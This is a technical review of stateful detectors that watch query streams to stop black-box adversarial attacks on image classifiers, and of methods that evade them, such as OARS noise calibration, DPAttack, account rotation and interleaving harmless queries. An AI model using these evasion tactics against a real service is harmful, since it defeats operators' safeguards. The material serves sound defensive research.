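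Ordinary pictures usually have a wider gap between the top two classes. Zimmer and colleagues found that 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures had a top probability above 0.9, which leaves the second class at least 0.8 behind. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, only 80% had a top probability above 0.5. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem there, although a low top probability does not always mean a tie, because the rest may be spread over many classes.

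Counting near ties across an account's queries gives much stronger evidence than a single near tie. If each of a user's pictures has an independent 5% chance of being a near tie, the chance of finding 20 or more among 100 is below one in a million.

### Near ties compared with fingerprints

Blacklight, the detector by Li, Shan and colleagues, has trouble with video because it flags similar images regardless of their labels. In tests by Lee, Fang and Chang, it flagged all 100 sequences of camera stills in the CIFAR-10 experiment and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet experiment when run with its default settings.

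Boundary detection counts near ties and does not compare pictures. If a camera films a lorry and the classifier labels every frame "lorry" with a probability of 0.97, the account collects no near ties, no matter how many frames it sends. But a camera pointed at something the classifier finds ambiguous could produce a near tie in every frame, and the calculation for unrelated pictures would no longer apply.

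An operator who ignores similarity can only spot an attack by noticing that the same account sent many near ties. Matching fingerprints link two queries regardless of who sent them, but two near ties may have nothing else in common. If 5% of a million harmless queries are near ties, an attack that adds 1,000 more to those 50,000 would hardly change the total.

An attacker can therefore avoid boundary detection by spreading the queries over many accounts. If an account could send 20 near ties before the operator reacted, an attack with 1,000 of them would need 50 accounts. If the operator instead monitors the share of near ties, one account may be enough. Sending 19 clear photographs with every near tie would lower the share to 5% and raise the total to 20,000 queries.

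Lee, Fang and Chang also object that boundary detection may react too late, because an attacker near the boundary is already close to success and can switch to another account or a substitute model. This is a serious weakness against attacks that stop soon after the label changes, such as FastDrop. It matters less against HopSkipJump, which reaches the boundary early and then makes thousands of queries near it to shrink the perturbation.

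A finished adversarial example may also lie well beyond the boundary. *ADDMU* (2022), a study of text classifiers, found that some detectors were identifying inputs near the boundary, whether or not those inputs were adversarial. It recommends testing detectors on examples that attackers have pushed further into the wrong class. A label-only attacker can push images further too, but an attack like HopSkipJump still has to search along the boundary first, and boundary detection counts those queries.

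Li, Zhang and colleagues designed both boundary detection and f-attack, so evading this detector is a limited test of the attack. Because f-attack makes large changes between queries, fewer of its queries should fall close to the decision boundary than in a HopSkipJump batch, but an operator who expected f-attack could choose stricter limits.

### The 2026 retest of f-mixup

In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang introduced f-mixup as an effective way to evade Blacklight, and tested Blacklight against HopSkipJump combined with f-mixup. For each dataset, they attacked 20 pictures and placed the first 50 queries from each attack among 5,000 dataset pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They ran Blacklight with its default settings and again with settings tuned for accuracy. The tuned settings removed nearly all false alarms. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

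| Dataset and attack | Default TPR | Default FPR | Tuned TPR | Tuned FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, with f-mixup | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, with f-mixup | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

Their paper defines these rates in two ways. It first defines the true positive rate as the share of malicious queries that the detector flags, which is the same as detection coverage. Just before the results, it redefines the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, and the false positive rate as the share that do not. The two rates would then always add up to 1. For f-mixup on CIFAR-10, they add up to 1.16 with the default settings and 0.66 with the tuned ones, so only the first definition fits the results.

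Default Blacklight therefore flagged about 43 or 44 of the 50 f-mixup queries on CIFAR-10, and about 45 or 46 on ImageNet. In a separate test with 20 sequences from each of five attacks, including f-mixup, Blacklight flagged every sequence within 50 queries. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that f-mixup evades Blacklight. An operator who rejected flagged queries would have left the attacker with only about five to seven labels from the first 50 queries.

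Mixing let a few more queries through, about six or seven on CIFAR-10 and three or four on ImageNet. That is roughly what one would expect if it changed only the binary search and not the near-copies in HopSkipJump's batch, though Lee, Fang and Chang do not explain how they combined the two methods. With the tuned settings, f-mixup gave no consistent advantage. Blacklight missed 34% of f-mixup's queries on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, compared with 32% and 50% for plain HopSkipJump.

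The false alarms are a reason for some caution about the default results. Lee, Fang and Chang attribute most of them to the camera stills, which made up 29% of the harmless pictures. But the false positive rate on ImageNet was 41%, so even if Blacklight flagged every still, it must also have flagged about 17% of the ordinary photographs. Li, Shan and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures. The retest's version of Blacklight may have flagged pictures too readily, which would also raise its coverage of attacks. Lee, Fang and Chang's own two-phase detector flagged all the f-mixup queries, with false positive rates of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet.

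They did not test f-attack, which does not have to send batches of near-copies as HopSkipJump does. But if f-attack sent 300 queries, and each pair had the roughly 1 in 2,200 chance of matching estimated for FastDrop, about 20 pairs would match. f-attack would need a much lower chance per pair to evade Blacklight.

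## Evasion by randomised queries: OARS and DPAttack

FastDrop both changes an image's frequency content and makes large changes between queries, so its success against Blacklight does not show how much the frequency content matters. Two other attacks help separate these effects. OARS evades Blacklight and PIHA without relying on frequency. DPAttack does use frequency, and the DPAttack paper tests it against Blacklight with and without random noise in the queries.

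### How rejections reveal the threshold

Feng and colleagues point out that when Blacklight or PIHA rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too close to an earlier one. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses that information to set the distance between queries in existing attacks. The attacker does not need to know which detector the operator runs, or whether there is one.

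The attacker first submits a small batch of noisy copies of the current image and counts the rejections. If there are too many, the attacker increases the noise, and otherwise reduces it. Repeating this as a binary search finds the smallest amount of noise at which the detector usually accepts queries, provided that rejections become rarer as the noise grows. The attacker then runs the attack with that amount of noise and draws a replacement for any query that the detector still rejects.

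HopSkipJump needs this adjustment at three points. The noise in each batch and the step that follows both have to be larger. The binary search back to the boundary has to stop early, because its last queries would otherwise be almost identical.

A single noise level can keep all the images in a batch apart from each other. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so if two copies of a picture are each moved a distance r in a random direction, they end up about 1.4r apart.

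Larger noise does not necessarily make the labels less useful. If the boundary is flat and the picture lies exactly on it, the label depends only on the direction of the random shift, not its size. The attacker loses precision where the boundary curves, or when the shortened binary search stops some distance away. In d dimensions, a random shift of size r typically moves the picture only about r/√d towards or away from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a shift of 2 moves it about 0.04. If the picture is much further from the boundary than that, nearly every label in the batch is the same and the attacker learns little. Larger noise therefore makes up for part of the precision lost by shortening the search.

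An attacker using OARS provokes rejections on purpose, so the operator can see that someone is sending near-copies. The method still works because the attacker loses only one query per rejection. Feng and colleagues report success rates and query counts but not how many queries the detectors flagged.

### Results for label-only attacks

Feng and colleagues added OARS to four label-only attacks. They ran HopSkipJump and QEBA as targeted attacks, and the Boundary Attack and SurFree as untargeted ones. SurFree tries random directions to find ones in which the boundary is closer, without estimating a gradient. They attacked 100 pictures from each of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (faces of 307 people), with 100,000 queries per picture and a root mean square limit of 0.05.

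Without OARS, none of the four attacks succeeded on any picture against either detector, and query blinding raised the rate to 2% at most. The table gives the success rates with OARS, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Dataset and detector | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 82% (1,615) | 98% (1,294) | 81% (145) | 98% (3,302) |
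| CIFAR-10, PIHA | 76% (2,811) | 95% (1,384) | 67% (155) | 90% (915) |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | 50% (27,620) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (1,006) | 38% (4,262) |
| ImageNet, PIHA | 91% (29,998) | 96% (22,947) | 100% (1,892) | 46% (1,278) |
| CelebA-HQ, Blacklight | 77% (31,512) | 93% (8,931) | 98% (167) | 73% (1,974) |
| CelebA-HQ, PIHA | 90% (30,934) | 100% (6,984) | 100% (175) | 70% (683) |

Other tests gave similar results. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the four attacks succeeded against Blacklight 83% to 99% of the time. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents a newer detector, reports that OARS attacks succeeded on 37% to 100% of images against Blacklight and PIHA. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, which presents a two-phase detector, reports that a modified Boundary Attack also evaded Blacklight.

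The attacks without OARS scored 0% partly because the rules of the test stopped them at their first rejection. When Feng and colleagues let the attacker replace rejected queries without adjusting the spacing, SurFree succeeded on 71% to 100% of pictures and the Boundary Attack on 7% to 80%. HopSkipJump and QEBA still failed every time, because they send large batches of queries around a single point and almost every replacement is also too close to another query.

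As in the earlier tests of Blacklight, a loose perturbation limit also helps the attacker. On ImageNet, a root-mean-square limit of 0.05 allows an l2 perturbation of 19.4, which is larger than FastDrop's typical change.

HopSkipJump and QEBA differ only in that QEBA draws its noise from fewer dimensions, such as smooth, low-frequency patterns. Without OARS, both attacks failed completely. With it, QEBA had the higher success rate in five of the six cases and tied in the sixth, usually with fewer queries. A narrower search therefore helps once the attacker has found a safe spacing between queries, but it does not evade the detector by itself.

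Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At those prices, Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries needed to evade a detector add less than $1 to the cost of an easy attack and about $18 to that of a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet. Choosing suitable search ranges takes about another 1,000 queries, but only once per dataset.

### Countermeasures to OARS

The most obvious response is to lower the similarity required to reject a query. Feng and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold on CIFAR-10 from 25 matching hashes to about 15. This raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time because the attacker recalibrated to space the queries further apart.

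Changing the length of the windows or the size of the rounding steps did not help either. With the threshold reset to keep false positives at 0.2%, all the attacks succeeded on at least 80% of pictures. Small differences between these settings mean little, because Feng and colleagues report QEBA's success rate against the default version as 98% in one table and 86% in another.

When Blacklight's fingerprint was replaced with the established perceptual hashes PHash and Facebook's PDQ, the score-based attack NES with OARS succeeded 99% and 96% of the time, respectively. Running Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10 lowered success rates, but they still ranged from 63% for SurFree to 91% for QEBA. The attacker treats the pair as one detector and looks for a spacing between queries that neither defence flags.

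If a detector bans accounts, the attacker can lose one with each rejection during calibration. But the attacker can find out whether bans apply by sending one picture repeatedly from one account until the service reacts, and then sending it from a second account. If the second account gets an answer, the service keeps a separate history for each account, and the attacker can run an ordinary attack and change accounts as needed. Against Stateful Detection on CIFAR-10, all four attacks tested this way succeeded every time, with SurFree using an average of 3 accounts, the Boundary Attack 14, QEBA 19 and HopSkipJump 21.

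The operator could also return a random label instead of a rejection, so that the attacker cannot tell when a query was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but they argue that an attacker might recognise random labels from their distribution. They also argue that the defence could cause the misclassifications it is meant to prevent. Someone who submits the same unaltered photograph twice might get a wrong label the second time.

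### How DPAttack chooses its first direction

Liu and colleagues designed DPAttack for attackers with very few queries, who cannot afford to start far from the boundary. The attacker first applies the cosine transform to blocks of the picture's brightness and colour channels, as JPEG does. For each wave, the attacker then measures how much its coefficient varies between blocks. If $I_z$ is the coefficient in block z, μ is its average and there are Z blocks, this is

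$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z}(I_z-\mu)^2}.$$

The attacker adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to each coefficient, converts the result back into pixels and notes whether each value went up or down. These signs form the first direction, which will move every value in the picture up or down by the same amount r. The attacker computes this from the original picture without sending any queries. Slow waves usually vary most in photographs, so neighbouring pixels tend to get the same sign and the direction looks like a patchwork.

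The boundary is close in this direction if the signs tend to match those of the true gradient. Liu and colleagues assume that a classifier is most sensitive to the waves that vary most in ordinary pictures, which would make the random pattern correlate slightly with the gradient. For two normally distributed values with correlation ρ, the expected product of their signs is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho .$$

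If ρ is 0.1, this is about 0.064, so 53.2% of the signs agree instead of 50%. Over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, matching signs outnumber opposite ones by about 9,600 on average. With independent random signs, the difference would typically be about 390 in either direction. A slight correlation can therefore bring the boundary much closer.

On ResNet-50, the average l∞ distance to the boundary in DPAttack's starting direction was 0.078. The median was 0.069, not far above the limit of 0.05 in the main tests. The distance was 0.32 to 0.36 for starts based on random noise or another photograph, and 0.354 for ADBA, which starts by brightening every pixel.

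The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. On ViT-B-32, a transformer network, the correlation between a wave's natural variation and the network's sensitivity to it was between 0.81 and 0.93 in all three channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, where all the tested networks were much more sensitive. Two simpler starts that don't use the picture's frequency statistics also came close to the boundary on ResNet-50. Runs of alternating sign reached it at an average distance of 0.108, and randomly coloured squares at 0.091. Much of the advantage over pixel noise may therefore come from having coherent patches, with a smaller gain from matching the picture's frequencies.

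### Success at small query budgets

After choosing the start, the attacker flips the signs of groups of pixels and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. ADBA forms these groups by position. DPAttack keeps each run of equal signs together, which reduces the number of units to search from 150,528 to about 6,000–20,000.

The table compares the two attacks on 200 images per network, with an l∞ perturbation limit of 0.05. The last network is a large CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions. Liu and colleagues tested it on ObjectNet, a collection of images of household objects in unusual positions.

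| Network | ADBA, 50 queries | DPAttack, 50 queries | ADBA, 100 queries | DPAttack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 55.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.0% | 49.5% | 42.5% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B-32 | 17.0% | 30.0% | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-H-14) | 7.5% | 39.5% | 20.5% | 50.0% |

This version of DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image. A version with a fixed block size succeeded within 10 queries on 37% of images on ResNet-50 and 18.5% on ViT-B-32, while ADBA succeeded on none. Those figures are slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose the fixed size that gave the best average success rate.

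DPAttack's frequency-based start matters most in the first queries. On ViT-B-32, the fixed version of DPAttack had a success rate of 30% at 50 queries. Replacing its search with ADBA's lowered the rate to 29.5%, compared with 17% for ADBA itself. At 300 queries, the same replacement lowered the rate from 74.5% to 63.5%, which equals ADBA's rate. By then, the advantage came from combining the start with a search that preserves its pattern.

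DPAttack is less effective when the overall change to the image must be small. With an l2 limit of 5 on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 18% of images within 100 queries and 63.5% within 5,000.

### What gets DPAttack past Blacklight

Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack against Blacklight on ViT-B-32, with a budget of 100 queries. They counted an attack as a failure as soon as Blacklight flagged it. BounceAttack, one of the attacks they compared with DPAttack, estimates the direction across the decision boundary from batches of labels, as HopSkipJump does.

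| Attack | Detected | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 0% |
| RayS | 100% | 0% |
| ADBA | 100% | 0% |
| BounceAttack, started from another photograph | 95% | 5% |
| DPAttack, no added noise | 76.5% | 24.5% |
| DPAttack, with added noise | 0% | 43% |

The result of 0% belongs to a variant that adds fresh random noise to each query. If d is the current pattern of signs and ξ is the noise, the attacker submits

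$$x+r\,\mathrm{clip}(d+\xi,\,-1,\,1),$$

where the clipping keeps every change within r. Liu and colleagues credit the noise with breaking the match between fingerprints.

Blacklight can catch the version without noise because successive queries share many pixels. When the attacker flips the signs of a small group and r doesn't change, every value outside the group stays the same, and so do most of the windows that Blacklight hashes. Fresh noise changes values across the whole image, so few windows stay the same, as with FastDrop.

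The frequency-based start helped the version without noise mainly by letting some attacks succeed early. Its successful attacks averaged 17 queries, and Blacklight flagged the others after an average of about 20. Its success rate of 24.5% is not far above the 17% DPAttack achieved within 20 queries with no detector. With noise, the success rate was 43%, compared with 48% in the undefended test, so hiding the queries reduced the success rate only slightly.

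Liu and colleagues did not add the same noise to the rival attacks in this test. The results of 0% and 95% to 100% therefore compare an attack adapted to Blacklight with attacks that were not, and provide little evidence about frequency.

A better comparison is with an attack that relies on randomness alone. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023), the attacker looks for a distribution of noisy pictures that fools the classifier with at least a chosen probability, then submits random draws from it. Blacklight flagged none of these queries, which the paper attributes largely to the randomness. Liu and colleagues ran a version of this attack with no frequency-based start against Blacklight on ResNet-18. Both it and DPAttack succeeded on every picture without detection, but the certifiable attack took 603 queries and DPAttack averaged 16. Randomness was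 enough to evade Blacklight, and DPAttack's better start and search reduced the number of queries.

These attacks made large changes, with average l2 sizes of 33.0 and 31.3, or about 21 brightness levels per value. Liu and colleagues also did not test DPAttack against PIHA, whose low-pass filter should remove much of the independent noise. An OARS attacker could increase the noise until PIHA stopped rejecting queries, but DPAttack does not adjust its noise in response to rejections.

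### When attacker and defender both adapt

OARS depends on the operator announcing each rejection. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023, later revised) tested a defence that gives a false answer instead. When a query looks like part of an attack, the service returns the second most likely class, so the attacker cannot easily tell a false answer from a true one.

Like Stateful Detection, their detector uses a neural network to encode each query. It judges a new query malicious if the query's encoding lies within a certain radius of the encoding of the last query it judged malicious. The simple version uses a fixed radius, while the adaptive version uses a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to set the radius for each query.

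False answers are particularly damaging to HopSkipJump's direction estimate. If every query in a targeted batch returns "not the target class", all the random shifts get the same sign. The average is then a random direction whose length shrinks towards zero as the batch grows.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, a program that adjusted the attack's step sizes and noise. In the harder cases, it also rotated, cropped or otherwise transformed the queries. They tested targeted versions of HopSkipJump and the Biased Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 queries and an l2 limit of 3. The table gives success rates on a normally trained network.

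| Attacker | Defence | Biased Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | False answers, fixed radius | 0% | 7% |
| Adaptive | False answers, fixed radius | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | False answers, adaptive radius | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive radius, trained in advance | 30% | 2% |
| Adaptive | Both learning, best case for attacker | 5% | 23% |
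| Adaptive | Both learning, best case for defender | 0% | 1% |
| Standard | Blacklight | 0% | 15% |
| OARS | Blacklight | 1% | 50% |
| Adaptive | Blacklight | 98% | 78% |

The fixed defence looked strong until the attacker adapted to it. The adaptive defence kept most of its advantage when both sides were learning, and the attacker's best result on handwritten digits was then 36%. The Biased Boundary Attack again helps show the role of frequency, because it already uses smooth noise. Its standard version never succeeded against Blacklight, but this is weak evidence because it succeeded on only 5% of pictures even without a defence. The adaptive version succeeded against Blacklight on 98% of pictures.

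The comparison with OARS is also less clear than it looks, because the test environment did not indicate when it rejected a query. The OARS attacker lacked this signal, which the method needs, and had to treat every answer other than the target class as a rejection. Even so, the adaptive defence reduced the success rate of OARS with HopSkipJump to 5% only after training against that attack. When the defence had trained against a different attacker, the rate was 50%, the same as with Blacklight.

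Accuracy on harmless pictures stayed between 91.4% and 91.7% in these tests, where about half of the queries came from an attacker. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues removed the attacker without retraining the defence, accuracy fell to between 90.5% and 91.0%. They also assumed that only one attack takes place at a time. The attacker's limit of 5,000 queries does not include the practice attacks in which the program learned its strategy.

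All the attacks in this study were targeted, which favours a defence based on false answers, because the second most likely class is usually not the one the attacker wants. An untargeted attacker succeeds with any wrong label, so Feng and colleagues' objection to random labels also applies here, since the service itself might mislabel a picture that the attacker has barely changed.

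## Detectors built to answer these evasions

OARS and FastDrop both get past Blacklight by making larger changes between queries. The operator can lower the similarity required for a match, but then harmless pictures match more often too. Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on what any single similarity threshold can achieve. Most newer detectors try to get around that limit by judging a series of queries together.

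### What a looser threshold costs

The limit applied earlier to FastDrop approximates their theorem. Let τ be the largest feature distance that the detector counts as a match, and let δ be the random noise that the attacker adds to an earlier picture, with standard deviation β in each of the d pixel values. As before, feature distances are K_L to K_U times the corresponding pixel distances.

The noisy copy can then match only if the noise has an l2 size of at most τ/K_L. Any two harmless pictures closer together than τ/K_U will also match. If harmless pictures are M apart on average, the share of pairs further apart than τ/K_U is at most M·K_U/τ. The false positive rate α_fp is therefore at least 1 − M·K_U/τ, which limits how large τ can be for a given rate. Combining the two conditions gives a limit on the detection rate α_det:

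$$\alpha_{det}\le P\big(\|\delta\|_2\le R\big)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(d/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac d2,\frac{R^2}{2\beta^2}\right),\qquad R=\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}} .$$

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The detector's chance of catching a noisy copy is at most the probability that the noise is smaller than R. Accepting more false alarms increases R, which raises this limit, while larger noise lowers it.

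The formula shows the direction of the trade-off but gives little information about its size. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases R by less than 1%. The limit is vacuous for Blacklight because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, which makes K_L zero and R infinite.

Hooda and colleagues measured false positives on a million pictures each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, except that for PIHA on ImageNet they used 100,000 and extrapolated. When they varied the threshold for Blacklight and PIHA, catching more noisy copies always meant flagging more harmless pictures, and this trade-off got worse as the noise grew.

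Hooda and colleagues found that larger noise also hinders the attacker, because gradients estimated with it were less effective at pushing the classifier towards an error. Their measurements do not depend on their proof of this effect, which cannot be right as stated. The proof implies that the estimate reaches the true gradient's length as the noise shrinks to zero, but the estimate actually shrinks to zero too.

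Better features are one way to improve the trade-off. *AdvQDet* starts from CLIP's image encoder and trains a few extra inputs to it. The training makes the features of altered copies of the same photograph more similar, and those of different photographs less similar. It does the same with copies perturbed by a white-box attack. Across seven attacks and five datasets, the detector caught an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five.

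Its designers also suggest returning the answer stored for the earlier, similar query instead of rejecting the new one. An OARS attacker would then have no rejections to calibrate against. Unlike a random label, a stored answer does no harm to someone who submits the same photograph twice.

### The two-phase detector

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) accept weak matches in a first phase and discard the false alarms in a second. The first phase compares windows of rounded pixel values, as Blacklight does, but rounds in steps of 80 brightness levels instead of 50. On ImageNet, it requires only about a tenth of its 75 windows to match, whereas Blacklight requires more than half.

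The rounding is also partly random. Each value has a small chance of going up one extra step, which happens to about one value in every two windows. Lee and colleagues added this because their modified Boundary Attack evaded Blacklight by changing one value in every window enough to cross a cutoff, which changes all the hashes but leaves most of the picture alone. Secret randomness should make it harder to work out the smallest change that avoids detection, though Lee and colleagues report no test of this evasion against their own detector.

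The system groups similar queries. Once a group contains 15, the second phase tracks the classifier's probability for the label of the group's first query. Frames from a fixed camera may look alike, but Lee and colleagues expect their probabilities to rise and fall independently. An attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers should instead produce a drift.

The Ljung–Box test measures such a drift. For n probabilities, it computes

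$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k},$$

where ρ̂_k is the correlation between values k places apart and h is the largest gap considered. If the values are independent, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. That gives a p-value, the probability of a Q at least this large by chance. Lee and colleagues treat a group as an attack if the p-value is below 0.025.

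Suppose the probability of "tiger cat" falls steadily over ten queries, from 0.95 to 0.05 in steps of 0.10. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.7. Using only this correlation, Q is 10 × 12 × 0.49/9, or 6.5, and the p-value is about 0.01, so the test flags the group. If the same ten values come in the order 0.65, 0.95, 0.45, 0.15, 0.75, 0.85, 0.05, 0.35, 0.55, 0.25, the correlation is −0.06, the p-value is about 0.83, and the group passes. The test needs a reasonably long series. A steady fall over only five queries has a correlation of 0.4 and a p-value of about 0.24, which is no evidence of an attack.

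Lee and colleagues compared their detector with Blacklight on the same mix of attack queries, dataset pictures and camera stills as in their retest of f-mixup. The table gives averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, true positives | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
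| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but also cut its detections by about a third on CIFAR-10 and two-fifths on ImageNet. The two-phase detector avoided most of that loss, but its average false positive rate of 0.06 means about 420 false alarms among 7,000 harmless pictures. The rate reached 0.09 in the test with the Boundary Attack.

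The system took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet, and the test included only the first 50 queries of each attack. Despite its true positive rate of 1.00, it must therefore have flagged most queries only after the classifier had answered them, whereas Blacklight can reject a query on arrival.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues built 100 harmless sequences for each dataset by adding fresh random noise to one picture 50 times. Default Blacklight flagged 97 of these sequences on CIFAR-10 and 76 on ImageNet, while the two-phase detector flagged none. But a HopSkipJump batch is also one picture with fresh random noise, so the second phase, which tests for drift, would probably pass such a batch if it received nothing else. It must therefore be detecting the approach to the decision boundary or the moves between batches. An attacker might be able to hide those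 by reordering the queries. This is an inference that Lee and colleagues did not test.

OARS finds a spacing between queries that the detector accepts. With only the new detector's first phase running, OARS versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack succeeded on none of 20 pictures per dataset within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, the HopSkipJump version succeeded on 35% of ImageNet pictures and the Boundary Attack version on 55%. OARS needed about twice as much noise to get past the new detector.

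Ordinary rounding with the same coarse steps also held these attacks to 0%, so the randomness was not what stopped them. The test may also have been hard on the attacker, since neither attack succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues do not state a limit on perturbation size, but they write elsewhere that OARS can produce adversarial examples with a lot of noise, so the 0% presumably depends on such a limit. The test also used only 20 pictures. If the true success rate were 10%, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing no successes.

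### Query provenance analysis

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the f-mixup group) describes a system, QPA, that combines weak matches in a different way. QPA builds a graph in which each query is a point. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one and weights the link by the share of hashes that match. For colour pictures, it uses PIHA's hashes. If the similarity is below a minimum taken from ordinary pictures, it adds no link.

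QPA's anomaly score for a connected group of queries is the sum of its link weights. Suppose an attacker sends 30 queries, and each one after the first shares 40% of its hashes with one earlier query. PIHA, whose threshold is 80%, would accept them all. If 40% is enough for a link, the group has 29 links of weight 0.4, and QPA gives it a score of 11.6. Two nearly identical harmless photographs that share 90% of their hashes would score only 0.9.

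QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the average. If the score is an outlier, a small neural network examines the shape of the group. HopSkipJump's batches form a chain of dense clusters, whereas Li and colleagues found that harmless queries link more haphazardly. Without this second check, the false positive rate rose to an average of 5.29% in their tests.

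QPA flagged an average of 96% of queries from ordinary attacks, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. Its false positive rate was 0.04%. It took about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with five for the other two. The table gives the success rates of the label-only attacks when Li and colleagues added OARS.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
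| HopSkipJump | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| QEBA | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| SurFree | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all the datasets and attacks, including two score-based ones, OARS succeeded on 4.08% of pictures against QPA, 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. Against QPA, OARS usually stopped because it could find no spacing that QPA accepted. This is good evidence that QPA resists OARS, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who knows that it adds up matches and tries to keep each group small.

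Such an attacker could also wait for resets, as with Blacklight. QPA clears its records every 24 hours, and Li and colleagues calculate that an average attack of 6,721 queries would then take 333 days. But SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA detected it after about 45, so waiting for resets would take about four days.

### Query update analysis

OARS can increase the distance between queries, but this does not necessarily change the angles between successive changes. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, base their detector, GWAD, on those angles. For three consecutive queries, it computes the two changes and their cosine similarity:

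$$\delta_i=x_i-x_{i-1},\qquad DS_i=\frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|\,\|\delta_i\|}.$$

In a HopSkipJump batch, three successive queries differ only in their random shifts u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are nearly perpendicular and have about the same length r. The changes between queries, u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, have a dot product of about −r² and a length of about √2·r each, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −r²/(2r²), or −0.5. Doubling the noise doesn't change this value. The steps of a binary search lie along one line, so their cosine is 1 or −1. NES submits each shift and then its opposite, which gives a cosine of about −0.71.

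Three unrelated photographs also give about −0.5 on average, for the same geometrical reason, but the spread differs. According to the supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025), values for CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.39, while values from an attack cluster at a few points. GWAD therefore makes a histogram of the last 256 values and passes it to a small neural network.

Park and colleagues trained this network on attacks against one CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected at least 99.4% of the sequences from six attacks on a different ImageNet classifier. On CIFAR-10, it also detected every QEBA and SurFree attack, though neither was in its training data. With OARS added, HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded on no CIFAR-10 images against GWAD, compared with 75% and 98% against Blacklight. Detection stayed above 99% even when the attacker varied the size of the noise from query to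 query.

An attacker can disturb the angles by putting harmless pictures between the attack queries. Detection was still perfect with 1.5 harmless pictures per attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and almost to zero with ten. The detector therefore forces an attacker to send more queries but doesn't make the attack impossible. On a busy service, other customers' pictures would break up the sequence without any extra queries from the attacker, unless the operator kept a separate record for each account.

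Park and colleagues responded with a screening step. It shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, keeps only the outlines and compares them with those of the previous 100 queries. Only pictures that resemble a recent one go on to GWAD. This brought detection back above 99% when the attacker sent ten harmless pictures per attack query. But the screen is a similarity detector with a threshold, so an attacker might be able to evade it as OARS evades Blacklight. Sending more than 100 harmless pictures after each attack query should also push that query out of the record. Longer records, which Park and colleagues tested up to 1,000 queries, would force the attacker to send more harmless pictures.

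### False alarms on video frames

Video is still difficult for the newer detectors. The table gives false positive rates from the two studies that compared a new detector with both Blacklight and PIHA on video frames. PIHA could not process the infra-red frames because it compares hues, which grey pictures lack.

| Harmless pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in YouTube videos | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% (QPA) |
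| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% (GWAD) |
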